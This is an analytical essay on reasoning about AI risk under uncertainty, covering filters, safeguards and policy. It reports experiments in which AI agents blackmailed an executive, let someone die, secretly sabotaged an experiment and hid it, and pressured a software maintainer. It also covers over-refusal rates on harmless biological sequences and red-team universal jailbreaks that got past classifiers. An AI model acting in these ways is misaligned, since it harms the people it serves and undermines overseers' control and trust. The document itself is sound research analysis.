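$$\min_c\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_s \pi(s)L(c,s)$$

Brown and Cox's robust optimisation against terrorists works this way. The table applies the rule to the original release example, where the expected loss was $1000p$ for open release, $5+95p$ for guarded release and 80 for withholding.

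| Plausible probability of a serious attacker | Open release | Guarded release | Withholding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.1% | 1 | 5.1 | 80 | Open release |
| 0 to 1% | 10 | 5.95 | 80 | Guarded release |
| 0 to 50% | 500 | 52.5 | 80 | Guarded release |
| 0 to 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | Withholding |

The rule is equivalent to expected-case reasoning when the set contains a single distribution, and to minimax when it contains every possible distribution. Widening the set moves the rule from the first toward the second, and in this example guarded release is best over most of that range. The rule lets policymakers express how much they trust the estimates without claiming to know the probability exactly or to know nothing about it. It also gives them a specific question to debate, because anyone who wants the company to withhold the model has to explain why a probability above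 79% is plausible.

Ben-Gad and colleagues reverse the procedure for cases where nobody can say how wide the set should be. The planner first sets the worst acceptable expected result, then chooses the option that stays acceptable over the widest range of errors in the estimates. Suppose the company can accept an expected loss of up to 20 units. Open release stays within that limit if the attacker's probability is at most 2%, and guarded release stays within it up to about 16%. Withholding is never acceptable, because its loss is always 80 units. Guarded release therefore leaves the most room for error. If the company could accept a loss of 80 units, withholding would be acceptable at every probability and the choice would change, so the planner has to justify the limit.

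Their main application is to military spending. They compare small, high-tech forces with large traditional ones, and assume that high-tech forces reduce the average loss from an attack but fail catastrophically more often. Planners who maximise expected welfare treat their best estimate of the threat as correct. Those who want protection against errors in that estimate would change both the total budget and its split between the two kinds of force. The numbers are hypothetical, but an AI safeguard could have the same pattern if it prevented most minor misuse but occasionally failed completely.

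### Preparing for a disaster without predicting it

Governments can also plan for an outcome without deciding how likely it is. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that American leaders could have foreseen many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. These leaders mostly hadn't planned for the most difficult forms the trends could take, and had to improvise. Chorev and Predd want national security leaders to prepare for disruption from AI whether or not they expect rapid progress.

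A government can prepare for an outcome without predicting that it will happen. It can plan for both a sudden leap in AI capabilities and a long stall, even though it would be inconsistent to predict both. A plan that costs $10 million and would save $50 billion in a crisis is worth having if the chance of the crisis is above 1 in 5,000. Officials still need rough probabilities to decide which plans to make first, since they have time for only a few.

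Assuming the worst would mean something quite different if the government acted today as though the crisis had already begun. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system might cause a loss of 1,000 units. A ban would cost 100 and prevent the loss entirely. Alternatively, the government could spend 2 units on monitoring and on the legal powers to impose the same ban quickly. If the danger is real, the monitoring has an 80% chance of revealing it in time. With $p$ as the probability that the danger is real, preparation has an expected cost of

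$$2+p\,(0.8\times100+0.2\times1000)=2+280p$$

| Probability that the danger is real | Do nothing | Prepare | Ban now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.3 | 100 |
| 5% | 50 | 16 | 100 |
| 50% | 500 | 142 | 100 |

Preparation is best when the probability of an AI disaster is between about 0.3% and 35%, so a policymaker can choose it without settling most of the dispute about how dangerous AI is. This range depends on how likely the monitoring is to give a warning. If the monitoring had only a 20% chance of working, the range would narrow to between about 1% and 12%, and if there were no chance of a warning, preparation would waste money. People who expect an AI disaster to come suddenly therefore have a reason to favour early restrictions, even if they agree with everyone else about its probability.

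Preparation would not always meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, because it still loses 2 units if the danger turns out to be imaginary. It would meet the standard if it had other benefits worth at least 2 units. Better surveillance of disease outbreaks, for instance, would help against natural epidemics as well as AI-assisted attacks.

Restraint can also be the better choice because it is easier to reverse. A government can lift a ban, although it can't recover the benefits people missed in the meantime. Nobody can recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them. A short delay before publishing the weights may therefore be more like preparation than like a permanent ban, provided someone uses the time to find out how dangerous the model is.

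## How the two ways of reasoning get confused

People often mistake a worst-case figure for what will probably happen, or take a reassuring average as proof that nothing worse is possible. Assessors can make this mistake within a single calculation, by multiplying so many cautious estimates together that they no longer know how cautious the result is. It happens more often when people use a result that others produced for a different purpose.

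### A contrived test read as a forecast

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it calls agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent pursues an aim of its own against its user's instructions. In the main scenario, described in *Good Models, Bad Choices*, the researchers gave 16 models from several developers a job at a fictional company, with access to its email and a mission to promote American industrial competitiveness. Each model could learn from the emails that the company was abandoning this mission, that it would replace the model immediately, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. The researchers also discouraged milder responses, for example by telling the models that the company's decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds.

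All 16 models resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. In a more extreme version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", a model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported that most models were willing to do this when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and the executive's plans.

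Nolan also quoted Anthropic's warning that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". Other reports were less careful. Çelebi (2025), in *Anthropic finds*, wrote that 96% of top AI models chose blackmail, but 96% was the share of trials that ended in blackmail for the model with the highest rate. The headline of Harvey (2025), *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*, turned the result into a prediction. A month earlier, the headline of Nolan's *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (2025) did not mention that the test was fictional, although the summary beneath it did.

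The experiment estimated how often a model resorts to blackmail in one situation. To forecast how often it will do so in use, someone also has to know how common each situation $s$ is:

$$P(\text{blackmail})=\sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{blackmail}\mid s)$$

Suppose companies run 100 million agent sessions a year, and one in a million resembles the test. A model with a 96% rate would then attempt blackmail about 96 times a year. If only one session in a billion resembles the test, it would do so about once a decade. Both forecasts are consistent with the same experiment, so forecasting from the 96% rate also requires an estimate of how often the situation will arise.

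In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI criticised the experiments along these lines. They compared research on scheming AI, which covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they had no estimate of how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

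Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers may be prompting their models in a similar way. They concluded that the blackmail scenario shows models can behave unethically but shows little about their propensity to do so, because it put strong pressure on the model and ruled out other ways of meeting its goal. They also suggested a test for experiments in which a model must choose between finishing a task and letting someone shut it down. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. If the model wavers in the same way, the apparent resistance to shutdown may be ordinary confusion about conflicting instructions. This explanation is less convincing for the blackmail scenario, where a model had to compose a threat and send it.

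Defenders of the experiments reply that an existence proof is useful because one counterexample, however strange the circumstances, can refute a developer's claim that a model always follows its rules. They say this does not require a control group, but agree that a claim about frequency does, because a researcher can produce almost any tendency by instructing the model to show it. They also reject the suggestion that Anthropic played down the limits of its test, and the warnings Nolan quoted support them. Summerfield and colleagues answer that even an existence proof has to be repeatable. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may have made a mistake, while one who keeps doing it is probably cheating. A 96% rate meets that requirement, so the experiment does establish that the failure exists.

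*AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations* adds that real deployments contain strange set-ups, because of common prompting techniques and faults in the software around the models. If so, situations like the test may be more common than critics assume. But this is a claim about $P(s)$, so researchers would have to study real deployments to support it.

The misreading comes partly from the experiment's purpose. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A vivid example is a good way to show that something can happen, but people tend to overestimate dangers they can easily picture. Policymakers also need to know how often it happens, which the experiment did not measure.

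Some researchers would accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reject this. A policymaker can act on weak evidence when the stakes are high, but first needs to know that it is weak. Forecasters should not inflate their probabilities for much the same reason.

Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators gave more guidance on interpreting a later round of tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 12 models through a simulation in which an AI agent objects to an experiment at an AI laboratory. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Another model hid its interference once, and the other ten never did. Lynch and colleagues warn that these rates cannot be used to rank the models, because they had searched for scenarios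 that produced failures and had refined this one partly on Gemini. The samples are also small, so a model that never sabotaged the experiment in 20 runs could still do so up to 14% of the time.

### A good score read as security

Average scores can understate danger, just as worst-case results can overstate it. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes many examples in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk about image classifiers, programs that identify what is in a picture. About a decade before the talk, researchers had discovered that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier fail. In one example, a classifier labeled a photograph as a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After changes that a person would hardly notice, it labeled the same photograph as guacamole with 99% confidence.

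Researchers proposed many defences, and Carlini wrote paper after paper showing that they did not work. One defence had appeared at a leading security conference. The protected classifier identified 92% of ordinary pictures correctly, and its accuracy went up when the inventors attacked it. Carlini found this suspicious, because a working attack should lower it. He changed one character in the attack code, and the accuracy fell to 5%.

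Average accuracy could not have revealed this weakness. If one picture in a thousand came from an attacker like Carlini, the classifier would still be right about 91.9% of the time, compared with 92% without an attacker. The inventors had attacked the defence themselves, but their attack was faulty, which made the defence look strong. A reader of such a result should ask whether someone who wanted the defence to fail had studied it and tried to break it.

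Carlini also looked at the best defences, because examples of bad work would prove little about a whole field. The defences' accuracy under attack seemed to rise steadily until 2020 but hardly improved over the next four years. By then researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on the problem. Carlini concedes that researchers may have made the problem too hard by assuming an attacker who had complete access to the classifier and could alter any pixel. He also says that nobody will really make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole, so the 5% figure is not a forecast of the classifier's performance in ordinary use.

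Carlini expected language models to be harder to evaluate than image classifiers. With an image classifier, everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake, and a standard mathematical method can search for one. He could usually judge a new defence for a classifier within two days. No formula determines whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous, and he thought nobody knew how to test a chatbot's defences as reliably. Language models might be easier to defend, because an attacker has fewer possible inputs, but that would not help a developer who could not tell whether a defence had worked.

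He recommends testing against an adversary even if the developer is only worried about accidents. If someone trying to cause a failure cannot do it, the failure is unlikely to happen by chance. This assumes the adversary is skilled and has searched widely, because a weak adversary gives false reassurance, as the faulty attack shows.

A similar confusion can arise when a developer trains a model to pass a safety test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the agentic misalignment tests, never resorting to blackmail. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reported that the problem was "now considered solved". Anthropic, however, said that its methods of checking models could not yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

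Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in the longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why*, explain why a perfect score can mislead. They trained a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including the blackmail scenario, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. However, training on situations so close to the tests did not improve the model's behaviour in a broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

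Training the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own gave the same improvement on the tests with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in the broader assessment. A good score is stronger evidence when the training did not resemble the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like those in the test, hardly ever resorted to blackmail there, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

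### A precaution read as a finding

A precautionary designation means treating a model as having reached a danger threshold because tests cannot rule out that it has. The companies have usually made this clear, but a summary can easily omit it.

| Model | Date | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic had not determined that the model had reached its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, but could no longer rule this out |
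| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out that the model was "Critical" in cybersecurity |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI declared that the model had reached "Critical" |

Only the last row reports a finding of danger. In the other three cases, the company had lost its evidence of safety but had no proof of danger.

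Suppose a company tests 100 models, 20 of which are dangerous. The test never clears a dangerous model, but it also fails to clear half of the harmless ones. The company therefore can't clear 60 models, of which 20 are dangerous. Failing the test raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 33%, so a model that fails is still probably harmless.

The company may still be right to protect all 60. If safeguards cost 1 unit per model and prevent a loss of 50 from each dangerous one, it would spend 60 units to avoid a loss of 1,000. Safeguards would be worth it for any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. A designation may therefore show only that the company thinks the chance of danger is above some low figure.

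Someone who reports that a company has admitted its model can help build a bioweapon has mistaken a precaution for a finding. Critics make the opposite mistake if they dismiss the safeguards because the company hasn't proved the model is dangerous, or conclude that the designation was wrong because the model turns out to be harmless. In the example, two-thirds of the designations are false alarms, yet the harm the policy prevents far outweighs its drawbacks.

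A forecaster plotting when AI systems became dangerous might also mistakenly enter May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, which is only when Anthropic could no longer show that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI's change in wording about Astra between August and September doesn't measure AI progress either, because a company can move from "cannot rule out" to "has reached" just by learning more about the same model.

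An outsider interpreting a designation needs to know which test results would have cleared the model and which would have confirmed the danger. Companies' policies often do not specify this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 companies and found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. These scores cover only published policies, and some companies may use stricter criteria internally. But outsiders who cannot see those criteria have to rely on the company to tell them whether a designation is a precaution or a finding of danger.

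### A scenario read as a prediction

A scenario describes one way that events could unfold. *AI 2027* is easy to mistake for a prediction because it has a detailed plot and a year in its title. But by publication, 2027 was only close to its authors' most likely date, and it was earlier than Kokotajlo's median.

The invented forecast below has the same shape.

| Year in which AI takes over AI research | Probability | Probability by the end of that year |
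|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 16% | 21% |
| 2028 | 14% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | |

The forecaster's most likely year is 2027 and their median is 2030. They think there is a 79% chance that nothing will have happened by the end of 2027. If nothing has, the evidence will favour a sceptic who put that chance at 97%, but only by a factor of about 1.2. The forecaster's median will also move past 2030, because the probability they gave to 2026 and 2027 has to go to later dates. The original forecast already implied this shift, though critics may accuse the forecaster of moving the goalposts.

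Details make a scenario easier to imagine but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. But that is not a reason to dismiss the danger, since many other scenarios could end the same way. Readers should therefore look for a probability for the general outcome, as well as for the particular path and date.

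Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, asks readers of *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) to imagine that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) has gone very badly. He then considers what could have caused this. But he thinks AI may well bring a golden age, and he tells readers not to take 2030 literally.

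Barak's possible causes of a bad outcome include catastrophic misuse, AI systems that escape human control, a few people seizing power, and a global shift towards authoritarian governments. He guesses that if things do go badly, it will probably be because of a "hot mess" of many problems with no single cause. This is a conditional probability. If the chance of a bad outcome were 10% and a hot mess accounted for 60% of bad outcomes, the overall probability of a bad outcome caused by a hot mess would be 6%. Quoting only the 60% would leave out the condition that things go badly.

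Barak considers several scenarios because a precaution against one can make another worse. Restricting access to powerful models might prevent some misuse, but it could also help a small group gain control over everyone else. In an invented example, a restriction cuts the expected harm from misuse from 10 units to 4 but raises the expected harm from concentrated power from 10 to 18. A government that treated the misuse scenario as a prediction would adopt the restriction and increase total expected harm from 20 units to 22.

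People can also use scenarios to work out what to watch for. Barak finds *AI 2027* more realistic than stories in which a single AI suddenly takes over. He thinks this scenario has become less likely but does not rule it out, and he expects warning signs if the world is heading that way. In the scenario, an AI secretly makes its successor even less loyal to its developers. Barak says that when current models misbehave, they are usually still trying to do their task in some way, rather than pursuing an unrelated goal. The Hugging Face attack fits this description, since the agents were trying to get a good score. Gemini's hidden sabotage in the simulations of Lynch and colleagues fits it less well, because the agent worked against its task. It may therefore be an early warning sign, although the researchers had been looking for this kind of failure.

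### A quiet record read as a lack of capability

*Good Models, Bad Choices* ends by noting that nobody had seen models misbehave so dramatically outside experiments. It takes this as a sign that safety training works under real conditions and that the blackmail results were corner cases, not a significant problem. It also presents the fact that only a skilled team had managed to produce the behaviour as reassuring.

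Other explanations are also possible. Few companies may have given a model so much freedom, the situation may not have arisen, or it may have arisen without anyone noticing. To show how much these possibilities matter, the table gives the highest rate of misbehaviour that is consistent, at 95% confidence, with no known incidents.

| Situations in which the model could have misbehaved | Share of incidents that someone would notice | Highest rate consistent with a clean record |
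|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | All | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% |

In the last row, even a model that misbehaved every time would have a 35% chance of a clean record. People should ask how many opportunities the model had to misbehave, and who was watching, before they take comfort in such a record.

A case has since come to light outside of testing. Lynch and colleagues describe an AI agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published an article attacking him personally to pressure him into changing his mind. This was not blackmail, and a single case does not show how common such behaviour is.

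A clean record is even weaker evidence of what a model could do for an attacker, because harm also depends on someone trying and on everything else the attack requires. Barak notes that cyberattacks are common while biological, chemical and nuclear attacks are very rare, and that anyone attempting the rare kinds must also obtain materials, make the weapon and distribute it without being caught. The lack of AI-assisted biological attacks could therefore mean that models can provide very little of the necessary knowledge, or that they can provide a great deal but their users cannot get the materials, and someone has to test the models to find out which.

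A record without serious incidents is good evidence for estimating expected harm. Suppose one analyst expects an average of three serious incidents a year and another expects one every ten years. A year without any has about a 5% chance if the first analyst is right and about a 90% chance if the second is, so it favours the second by a factor of about 18. The evidence becomes weaker as developers release more capable models or give them more freedom, because the record then describes conditions that no longer exist.

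People who expect the worst can also misread a clean record. According to Barak, some argue that models are already scheming, so well that nobody has caught them. A clean record doesn't support this claim, since the record would also be clean if no model were scheming, and it can't refute the claim if the imagined schemer never makes a mistake.

Barak suggests monitoring models throughout training, so that developers have a chance to catch scheming before a model becomes good at hiding it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and that each of three checks during training would catch a schemer 60% of the time. If the checks are independent and none finds anything, the probability that the model is scheming falls to less than 2%. The probability would fall less if a model that can fool one check can usually fool the others, so developers should make the checks as different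 as they can.

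## What each way of reasoning implies for guardrails

Someone designing guardrails for an AI model has to decide what nobody should be able to do with it, how strictly to filter conversations, who may use it with fewer restrictions, and how much of the remaining risk to accept. These decisions call for different kinds of reasoning.

| Decision | Main way of reasoning | What the designer needs to know |
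|---|---|---|
| What must be impossible | Worst case, within a threat model | Whether any route to the harm is still open |
| How strictly to filter | Expected cost | How often the filter is wrong, and what each mistake costs |
| Who gets access to what | Expected cost for each group of users | What the group gains, and what one dishonest member could do |
| How much remaining risk to accept | Expected harm, with extra weight on disasters that nobody can estimate well | The total left after all the guardrails |

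Engineers can look for routes to a harm that are still open, but how much risk to accept is a value judgement, and they have no more authority to make it than anyone else. Decisions about filtering and access need both worst-case and expected-case reasoning, because a rule that works well on average may do little to stop someone who has studied it.

### When to block a conversation

Let $q$ be the probability that a conversation is harmful, given everything the filter has detected. If the company blocks it, there is a chance of $1-q$ that it has turned away a harmless user, at a cost of $C_{FP}$ (FP stands for false positive). If the company lets it through, there is a chance of $q$ that it has contributed to harm, at a cost of $C_{FN}$ (FN stands for false negative). Blocking has the lower expected cost when $(1-q)\,C_{FP}<q\,C_{FN}$, which rearranges to

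$$q>\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If allowing a harmful conversation is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should block only conversations that are more likely to be harmful than not. If allowing a harmful one is 99 times as bad, the company should block any conversation with more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

When harmful conversations are very rare, even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless ones. Take a chatbot that has 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are harmful. A filter that detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag about 9.5 harmful and 10,000 harmless conversations on an average day. The chance that a flagged conversation is harmful is therefore

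$$\frac{9.5}{9.5+10{,}000}\approx 0.095\%$$

The table shows what the company should do with the flagged conversations, counting each wrong block as a cost of 1.

| Cost of a miss | Probability needed to justify blocking | Daily cost of wrong blocks | Daily harm prevented | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99% | 10,000 | 950 | Let them through |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 95,000 | Block |

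The break-even point is where a miss costs about 1,050 times as much as a wrong block. To find the real ratio, the company needs to estimate expected harm. If one harmful conversation in 100,000 leads to an attack that does $100 million of damage, a miss costs $1,000 on average. If a wrong block takes 10 cents' worth of a user's time, the ratio is 10,000 to 1.

A flag that justifies blocking a reply may not justify anything harsher. Suppose banning an innocent customer does as much harm as 1,000 wrong blocks, and failing to ban a real attacker does as much harm as 10,000. The company should then ban someone only when the chance that they are an attacker is above about 9%. A single flag puts that chance at 0.095%, which is far too low to justify a ban.

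The company and the public may also want different filters. Wrong blocks annoy the company's customers, but strangers suffer most of the damage from a miss. A company that bore only 5% of that damage would face a ratio of 500 instead of the public's 10,000, and it would save money by ignoring the flags. A government could correct this by making companies pay for more of the harm or by setting a minimum standard for filters.

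In specialised fields, wrong refusals can be much more common than 0.1%. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often three of Anthropic's models refused to work with biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet therefore stops about 6 more of every 100 toxins than Opus does, but also about 31 more of every 100 harmless sequences. If one sequence in 1,000 were a toxin, Sonnet's extra strictness would be worthwhile only if letting a toxin through did more harm than about 4,800 wrong refusals. The two models' error ranges for toxins overlap, so Sonnet may not actually stop more toxins than Opus. *BioFirewall* also warns that a refusal is not a finding that the sequence is dangerous.

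A company can reduce wrong blocks by checking flagged conversations again. Suppose a second, more expensive filter detects 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Of the roughly 10,010 conversations that reach it each day, it blocks about 9 harmful and 100 harmless ones. A blocked conversation now has about an 8% chance of being harmful, so blocking is worthwhile even if a miss is only 100 times as bad as a wrong block. The 1% is probably optimistic, because a harmless conversation that one filter flags will often be flagged by another.

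OpenAI uses a strict version of the blocking rule for its own AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when monitoring suggests that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. If a missed breach does 500 times as much harm as a pause, pausing is right whenever the chance of a real breach is above 0.2%, and the chance will often still be above that after half an hour of inconclusive checking. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

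### The detection rate against an attacker who adapts

The blocking rule minimises expected loss, but estimating its detection rate requires worst-case reasoning. A company can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, because people with harmless questions are not trying to set off the filter. Attackers, however, will study the filter and change their approach to get past it, so the rule must use the detection rate that holds after they have adapted. A rate measured on last year's harmful requests may be far too high.

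The next table varies only the detection rate, with 10 million conversations and a 0.1% false-alarm rate as before. The last column gives the point at which the company would do better to refuse every conversation, including those the filter passed.

| Detection rate | Filter worth using if a miss costs more than | Refusing everything better if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,050 wrong blocks | 20 million wrong blocks |
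| 50% | 2,000 wrong blocks | 2 million wrong blocks |
| 5% | 20,000 wrong blocks | 1.05 million wrong blocks |

If attackers reduce the detection rate to 5%, the filter is no longer worth running when each miss does 10,000 units of harm, because it prevents 5,000 units of harm a day at a cost of 10,000. If each miss does 5 million units of harm, the filter is good enough at 95% detection, but at 5% the company should withdraw the service. So expected-case reasoning also leads to a flat prohibition when misses are harmful enough and attackers can evade the filter.

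A company would normally refuse one dangerous subject rather than withdraw the whole service. If all ten of a day's harmful conversations concern a subject that comes up 20,000 times a day, and a filter catches 95% of them, refusing the subject altogether is better than filtering it when a missed harmful conversation does more than about 40,000 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. If the filter catches only 5%, the threshold falls to about 2,100 times. This assumes that the company can recognise the subject even when an attacker disguises it.

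A low number of catches is not in itself a reason to switch a filter off, since the filter may have deterred some people who could come back if it were removed. If removing it raised the number of harmful conversations from 10 to 100 a day, even the filter with a 5% detection rate would be preventing about 90 undetected harmful conversations a day, most of them by deterrence.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost and what they stopped

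Anthropic has published both kinds of measurement for a filter in use. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced AI models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples that follow a written set of rules, called a constitution. The 2025 system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

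*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the 2025 design that flagged only 0.05% of traffic in a trial alongside the real service. It needs less than a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier prototype, which used about 50% more than the 2025 design. If the 2025 design still adds 23% to the computing power required, the successor would add slightly less than 1%.

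On 10 million conversations a day, the 2025 system would wrongly block about 38,000 and its successor about 5,000. If both caught 9.5 of the 10 harmful ones, the 2025 system would be worth using only if missing a harmful conversation did more damage than about 4,000 wrong blocks. For the successor, the threshold would be about 530. A filter that makes fewer wrong blocks can therefore be worth using against less serious harms, even if it detects no more attacks.

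Anthropic tested its safeguards by paying people to look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in a field. This is a worst-case test, because an attacker who finds such a method can reuse it and share it. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

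| System | Queries by attackers | High-risk weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Prototype that judges replies together with the user's request | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Cheaper two-stage version of the prototype | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

The prototype looks twice as secure as the 2025 design, but two weaknesses are too few to be sure. Even if it were no better, participants would have about a one-in-five chance of finding two or fewer in that many queries. Combining the results for the two newer systems lowers that chance to about 2%. Both calculations treat queries as independent, but a participant who finds a promising approach will keep refining it.

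The final system did best. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming (authorised attacks to find weaknesses), nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the detail an unprotected model would give. But nobody in the paid programme had managed this with the two-stage version either, and outside experts then found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paid programme had therefore made the two-stage version look more secure against a skilled and determined attacker than it was, and the same may be true of the final system.

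Getting past a filter can also make a model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may therefore have a less capable model than tests with the safeguards switched off would suggest. Designers shouldn't count on this, though, because some attacks reduce accuracy less than others and attackers will look for those.

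### Why layers fail together

Companies rarely rely on one filter. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that together they miss 1%. The correct formula is

$$P(\text{both fail})=P(\text{first fails})\times P(\text{second fails}\mid\text{first fails})$$

and the last term is 10% only if the layers fail independently. An attack that fools one filter is often the kind that fools another.

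Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1% if their failures were independent. But if half of each layer's misses come from a weakness all three share, the combined system misses about 5% of attacks, 50 times as many. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help. An attacker who discovers the weakness can use it every time, so against that attacker the layers together give no more protection than one layer would.

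The designer should choose guardrail layers that fail for different reasons. Cunningham and colleagues combined a separate AI model that reads the conversation with a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity of the model producing the answer. The two detectors seemed to pick up different signs of danger, so they did better together than either did alone. They may still miss the same dangers if they learned from similar examples.

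Layers differ more when an attacker needs different things to get past each one. Getting past a filter takes technical skill, while getting past an identity check takes a false or stolen identity. Participants took 100 hours to find the only universal jailbreak discovered for the prototype. If a company closed accounts after about five hours of suspicious activity, someone repeating that search would need about 20 accounts, and an identity check would make each one harder to get. An attacker could defeat any of these layers, but getting past one does not help with the others.

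Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that aircraft engineers must design a civil aircraft so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. The paper calls the fatal Boeing 737 MCAS crashes an egregious failure to deal with the hazards of a single faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of diversity or defence in depth in the AI safety frameworks they had examined. That has since changed at OpenAI, whose *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection and says that the company no longer relies on isolation alone to contain its most capable models.

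### Different safeguards for different users

The blocking rule can lead to different decisions for different users. In the next example, a miss causes a loss of 10,000 whoever the user is. Wrongly refusing a member of the public causes a loss of 1, while wrongly refusing a security company causes a loss of 50, because a software flaw may go unfixed. The developer has checked the company's identity, so a flagged request from it is also less likely to be harmful.

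| User | Chance that a flagged request is harmful | Probability needed to justify blocking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | 0.1% | 0.01% | Block |
| Checked security company | 0.01% | 0.5% | Allow |

A developer that applies one rule to everybody must either refuse useful requests from defenders or allow dangerous ones from the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have both introduced tiers. Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, each with different safeguards. OpenAI uses a single name, GPT-6 Astra, but restricts access to the model's cybersecurity capabilities, so anyone quoting a refusal rate for Astra needs to say which users it applies to.

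In either arrangement, the restrictions offer no protection if someone steals the weights, so the developer has to secure the weights to the standard the unrestricted model requires, however heavily restricted the public version is.

Worst-case reasoning also limits how far the trusted tier can grow. If each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance of containing someone who would misuse the model, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of 50 organisations does. With 5,000 organisations, the chance is more than 99%. A developer with a large trusted tier should therefore assume that it includes an attacker, monitor its members and limit what any one of them can do. But keeping the tier small can exclude small companies and public hospitals, which also need to find flaws in their software.

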